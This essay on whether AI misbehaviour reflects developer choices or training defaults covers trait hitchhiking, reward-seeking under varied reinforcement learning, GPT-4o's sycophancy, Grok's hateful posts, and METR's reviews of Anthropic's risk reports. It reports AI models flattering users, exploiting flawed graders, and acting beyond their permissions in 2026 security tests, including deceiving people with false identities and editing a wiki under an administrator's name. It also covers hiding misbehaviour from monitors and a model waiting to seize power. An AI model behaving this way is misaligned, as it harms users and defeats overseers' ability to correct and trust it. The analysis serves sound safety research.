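A developer can reward one thing and get more of another. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. There it gives the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in a model's responses, the change over one step of training is

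Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and *T* is the average of *s* over the model's responses. *ω* is a response's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when responses that show the trait gain more probability than the rest. If researchers measure the trait inside the network, the equation needs a second term, because training can change how the network represents the trait.

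Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a suggestion from another person. Half the time it copies the suggestion, and otherwise it works out its own answer, which is right 40% of the time. Developers reward only correct answers. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.1 and lowers the probabilities of wrong responses to the same question so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

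When the suggestion is correct, copying rises from 50% to 55%. When it is wrong, correct responses rise from 20% to 22%, incorrect responses fall from 80% to 78%, and copying falls from 50% to 48.75%. If three-quarters of the suggestions are correct, copying rises on average to about 53.4%, so Δ*T* is 0.034. If only a tenth are correct, it falls to about 49.4%. The reward does not depend directly on copying, but copying still increases when the suggestions are correct often enough.

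Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a small language model. They varied the share of correct suggestions in training from 10% to 90% and trained three models at each setting. When at least half of the training suggestions were correct, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely matched the change.

The equation is true by arithmetic, so that match is less impressive than it sounds. To use the equation, a researcher needs the probabilities from both before and after the training step. It measures how much a trait has spread through selection, but it can't be used to predict which traits will accompany a high score. Dafoe's broader theory of selection has a similar problem, because it becomes informative only when someone specifies what the selecting process favours.

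Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, tries to specify this for reinforcement learning. It divides the change in a trait among the training pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of task together with the way of scoring them), such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

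A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Each habit starts out 1,000 times stronger than the general strategy, and each round of training strengthens the general strategy and that environment's habit by 1%. After 1,000 rounds in one environment, the habit is still 1,000 times stronger. If the developer instead spreads those rounds evenly over ten environments, each habit gets 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy gets all 1,000, grows about 21,000-fold, and ends up nearly eight times stronger than any habit.

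A model that seeks reward and a model that tries to do what the user wants would both succeed in every environment with an accurate grader, so a variety of environments alone should help both. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes, because only the reward-seeker exploits them. So the prediction is most worrying for a company that adds many environments quickly and checks their scoring poorly. Better graders would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking, but they would not penalise a reward-seeker whose answers were already correct.

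### Human choices and recurring tendencies

Much of this evidence fits social shaping. Changing 1% of the training text, a single instruction or the choice of teacher had large effects on behaviour. A determinist who claimed that any capable language model must behave in a certain way would have trouble explaining why describing cheating as acceptable made so much difference.

Yet people chose the rewards and teachers in these experiments without choosing all the consequences. Pelto's reindeer herders similarly wanted the snowmobile but not the wild herds that resulted. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is useful and graders are often imperfect, so many companies may see the same side effects without copying one another. These side effects are a default relative to current methods. They could recur for years even if every company had the technical ability to prevent them, because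 someone must still notice the problem, know a remedy and pay for it.

On a strong social-shaping view, different choices by developers should lead to lasting differences in models' tendencies. A determinist would expect the same tendency to return as training continues, whatever developers did at the start. Existing experiments mostly compare models after a fixed amount of training, so they can't show which pattern is more common.

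A useful experiment would give the same reinforcement learning to pairs of models that, like those of Tice and colleagues, were pretrained on different text about AI. Researchers would measure the gap between the models repeatedly as training continued. If the gap disappeared, the later training would matter more than the text. If it persisted or grew, early choices would have lasting effects, as path dependence predicts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group behind the pretraining study, suggests that one way a gap could grow is through "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

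*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used a version of this design to study ability. It took models from different stages of one pretraining run and trained them on the same responses with the same random rewards. It repeated the comparison 16 times, and the models still responded differently, so the starting point mattered. The study did not measure misalignment, but researchers could use the same method to do so.

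Researchers could test the prediction about variety by spreading a fixed amount of computing over one, ten or a hundred environments, using accurate graders in half the runs and flawed ones in the other half. If reward-seeking rose with variety under both kinds of grader, that would suggest it is hard to avoid in broad training. If it rose only with flawed graders, the remedy would be to fix the graders. Researchers would also need a measure of reward-seeking that doesn't rely on cheating, because a reward-seeking model trained with accurate graders might never have a reason to cheat.

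Researchers would have to repeat each condition many times. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times while letting it set its own rewards. Every run began with the same model and the same questions in the same order, but the results ranged from a model that professed love for the universe to one that praised its own answers as perfect. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and few developers would use such loose rewards, but it shows that a single run can differ greatly from what a training method usually produces. Even ten runs would miss a tendency about 6% of the time if it appears in a quarter of all runs.

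Finally, several companies could apply different remedies to the same tendency, keep training, and record every attempt, including failures. The remedies could change the training text, the graders or the task description. If most of them still worked after much more training, the tendency would depend heavily on human choices. If the tendency came back in nearly every case, at companies with separate data and methods, that would be the best evidence so far that it is a default developers can delay but not easily remove.

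## AI models in use and the decisions behind them

Training experiments show what can change a model's behaviour, but a company with a product to release may make different choices from a researcher. The best evidence of those choices is the companies' own records. Noble reconstructed the Air Force's decisions about machine tools from detailed records of what it paid for. AI companies keep most such records secret, but after an embarrassing failure they sometimes publish a dated account of what they changed and why. Two accounts from 2025 follow a bad update from the decision to its reversal. The companies were explaining their own mistakes, so the accounts are more reliable about dates than about causes.

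### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, among other improvements, but it also made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

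During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can start to favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

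OpenAI could have stopped the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

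By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over problems of this kind.

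People made the important decisions, including the one to reverse course, which fits social shaping. But the flattery also looks like a default of the training method. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, so any company that trains on its users' approval is likely to face the same pressure. The episode also weakens the argument that competition favours well-behaved AI because buyers want it, since these users preferred, at least for a few days, a model that was worse for them. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much each change contributed. To find out, the company would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

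### Grok's sixteen hours

On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update brought back some old instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

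xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

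This is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI's account, because xAI could run the same model again with different instructions. But xAI and its owner, Musk, disagreed about the cause. The company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In his 12 July post complaining about Grok's instructions, Musk instead blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reports.

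Both could be right, because an instruction to match the tone of a hateful post produces hate speech only if the model will write it. xAI's experiments varied the instructions but not the model, so they could not measure what the model contributed. Testing the same three lines on several companies' models would have been more informative. xAI also had a commercial reason to blame the prompt, because it had launched a new model, Grok 4, a few days before giving this explanation.

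Both companies reversed their mistakes within days, whereas the electric power systems Hughes studied took decades to build and became very expensive to redirect. But the reversals were quick partly because the failures were obvious and the companies could easily restore an earlier set-up. A harmful tendency that users like, or that nobody notices, could last much longer.

### What companies say they want

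Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules, including rules about whose instructions take priority when they conflict, while Anthropic's constitution focuses more on the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The companies also use these documents to train and test their models.

For a historian, such documents are evidence of intentions. Andrew Ure's claims for the self-acting mule showed what mill owners hoped for, but the spinners kept their positions. The Model Spec likewise discouraged sycophancy before April 2025, but OpenAI still released a sycophantic model. The reward signals worked against the stated aim, and the release tests did not check for sycophancy. xAI's mention of "core values" describes a similar gap between intention and result.

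A published aim is still useful because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with it. Anthropic does something similar in its August 2026 risk report, which uses the constitution as one standard for defining misalignment (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). However, a model could follow such a document perfectly and still do harm if the document is mistaken or its authors did not foresee the situation.

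### Why today's behaviour might persist

The companies expect to revise these documents. OpenAI writes that its Model Spec looks "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic says its constitution is likely to change in important ways. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) that the behaviour companies choose now may still carry over to much more capable models, and describes four ways this could happen.

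Models can pass on behaviour directly, because companies train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. Filtering that text may not prevent this. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat and kept only the reasoning from runs in which it did not cheat. They then trained another model on this reasoning, without the instruction, and it still picked up a tendency to cheat. New models also read what people write online about Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and may imitate it. Forethought expects developers to overcome this inertia fairly easily for specific, visible behaviours, because they can write training examples against them. Broad attitudes may be harder to change.

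Companies also have internal reasons to keep their existing behavioural documents. Lawyers, engineers, executives and others have had to agree on the document, and reopening it takes time. Engineers have built training methods around it, and the people who wrote it may be proud of it. Companies have also seen where the current behaviour fails over billions of conversations, while a new design could fail in ways nobody has seen. Forethought thinks this caution would matter most if AI systems began improving their successors very quickly. The people in charge would be under intense pressure, and they might keep the existing document just to avoid making another decision.

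Customers can resist change too. Forethought notes that OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because people had grown attached to its manner. Software developers also rely on models to refuse certain requests, and would have to add their own safeguards if a model stopped refusing. This resistance applies only to existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

The last mechanism is public expectation. If people know that AI models are impartial about politicians and about the companies that make them, a government or chief executive who demands a loyal model has to break a visible norm. Forethought thinks this mechanism would mostly protect behaviour that the public considers good.

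Forethought recommends that companies prepare alternative documents, training data and tests before they need them. It also advises particular care when models enter a new kind of situation, such as bargaining with people who are not their users, because the first habits may set a precedent.

### The lesson of the keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of path dependence, and the economic historian Paul David described its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the 1870s, when a typewriter's metal arms easily jammed, and its designers arranged the letters partly to prevent this. Typists then learned the layout that employers had, and employers bought the machines that typists could use. Jamming later stopped being a problem, but by then it was too costly for typists and employers to switch layouts separately. David cited US Navy experiments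 from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy had found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was little good evidence for Dvorak's layout. The Navy had measured the progress of its Dvorak and QWERTY typists in different ways, and Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an expert on such studies. In a 1956 government study, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why employers had not retrained their typists if doing so paid for itself in ten days, since any firm with a room full of typists could have kept the gain.

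Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted, even on phones, which have no metal arms to jam. They disagree about whether its survival did much harm, and Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument because David's case relied on a weak experiment. Forethought therefore needs to show both that current AI behaviour will persist and that it will be worse than some available alternative. It expects the second because rules written for today's models may not suit far more capable ones, which is plausible but still a prediction.

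Forethought's points about customers and software developers closely match David's account, in which people's skills and equipment depended on each other. But OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, and no typewriter company could have retrained the world's typists that quickly. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a change in this situation, because one company controls the model and gains if customers prefer the new version. Bad behaviour that costs the developer money should therefore be easier to remove than QWERTY. Behaviour is more likely to persist if it harms people outside the company, or if it will become dangerous only in a more capable model, because the developer then has less to gain from paying to fix it now.

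The evidence for Forethought's first mechanism, in which models pass traits to the models they teach, comes from training experiments, such as those in which a model acquired traits from its teacher's answers. The keyboard offers no parallel, because typewriters aren't trained by earlier typewriters. Nobody has yet shown how many generations of models a trait passed on this way would survive when developers are trying to remove it.

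### Incidents with real victims

Flattery and offensive posts are failures in what a model says, but AI agents can also take actions. In 2026, companies and governments reported several cases in which agents acted against people's wishes. Most happened during tests or training, but they affected real computer systems and real people, unlike the invented scenarios in the blackmail tests.

The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident on 4 August. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the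 true rate in that test could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, adds that agents in the test created false human identities to deceive people.

Anthropic has also found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

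Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a misleading rate of misbehaviour, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. Every run of the British test provided that chance. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask for help with hacking.

Whether these incidents support the argument about defaults depends on their cause. In a letter to the US Congress, Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later retreated from the letter. Misconfiguration can't explain the British incident, because the internet access there was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a more convincing explanation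 that combines poor security with two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault resembles the narrow kind of instrumental convergence from the dispute over shutdown tests. The incidents are evidence that such behaviour can affect real systems, but they don't show that any model has a lasting aim of its own.

### Who reports, and when

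Historians who study famous machines see an unrepresentative sample, and collections of AI incidents have the same problem. A case enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises it as misbehaviour and decides to publish it. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. On 26 May, they began making some edits under the name of one of the site's administrators, in one case by replacing a Latin letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public, so anyone counting published incidents during that time would have missed it.

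Changes in reporting can also hide or exaggerate a trend. Suppose that in one year people give AI agents 10 million tasks, the agents misbehave in 1 of every 10,000, and people report 1% of these cases, producing 10 reports. The next year people give them 40 million tasks, the rate of misbehaviour halves, and press interest raises the share reported to 3%, producing 60 reports. A count of reports would suggest that misbehaviour had become six times as common, although agents were half as likely to misbehave on any given task.

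The opposite error is possible if models become better at hiding what they do. In October 2026 METR published an article on AI systems that cover up evidence of misbehaviour, according to its list of publications, *Updates*. The same month it reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A company whose monitoring misses the most carefully hidden misbehaviour would see few incidents and might conclude that its models were well aligned.

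Outside investigators can reduce these biases if companies let them see records that nobody chose for publication. METR began this work with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed. Incident collections show what can go wrong, but nobody can yet use them to calculate how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

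### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low, but warned that other misbehaviour might have gone undetected. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's next report, published in August, raised the company's own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

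Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with several claims. Anthropic's models are probably not hiding strong abilities. The misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If a model tried to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably limit the damage in most cases.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher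 risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not examine the models for this purpose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. On this evidence, METR's doubts about the method are better supported than its estimate of the risk, because a reader can find a gap in an argument without access to the models.

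A model may be safe because it can't cause a catastrophe, because it is not inclined to, or because people would stop it. METR relied mainly on the first reason, which becomes weaker as models become more capable. This may already be happening. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

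### From present models to more capable ones

Anthropic cites experience with its earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. This argument is reasonable when a new model resembles the earlier ones and faces similar situations, but it is much weaker when the new model can do things that no earlier model could.

If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving in each task, the chance of it completing 10,000 tasks without misbehaving would be less than 1 in 20,000. If a model does complete them all without misbehaving, we can practically rule out that rate. But the same record would not help us distinguish a model that would never seize power from one that would do so only if it was likely to succeed. Neither has had a realistic opportunity, so both would have a perfect record. If we thought the two equally probable before the tasks, we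 should still think so afterwards, even after another million tasks of the same kind.

Tarsney argues that an agent gambles on absolute power only when its chance of success is high enough. An agent with unchanged goals could therefore behave well for years, without plotting in secret, and then stop behaving well when its abilities improved. Developers also change the training between models. If reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks does encourage reward-seeking, the next model may have different inclinations as well as greater abilities.

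An optimist could reply that capability grows in steps, so warning signs should appear before a catastrophe. Some models would presumably misjudge their chances, try to take control too early and fail. The incidents of 2026 involved narrow tasks, and none was an attempt to take control of a company or a country. That is mildly reassuring, but the argument depends on the steps being small and on people noticing the failures. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and inclinations change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

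Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies' models may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to, as with the blackmail tests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

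Forethought's argument gives some reason for optimism, because good behaviour can persist as well as bad. If honesty carries over from one model to the next through training text, company habits and public expectation, the honesty of today's models is some evidence that their successors will be honest too. But only learned behaviour can carry over in this way, and no model has yet learned how to behave when it could take control and nobody could stop it.
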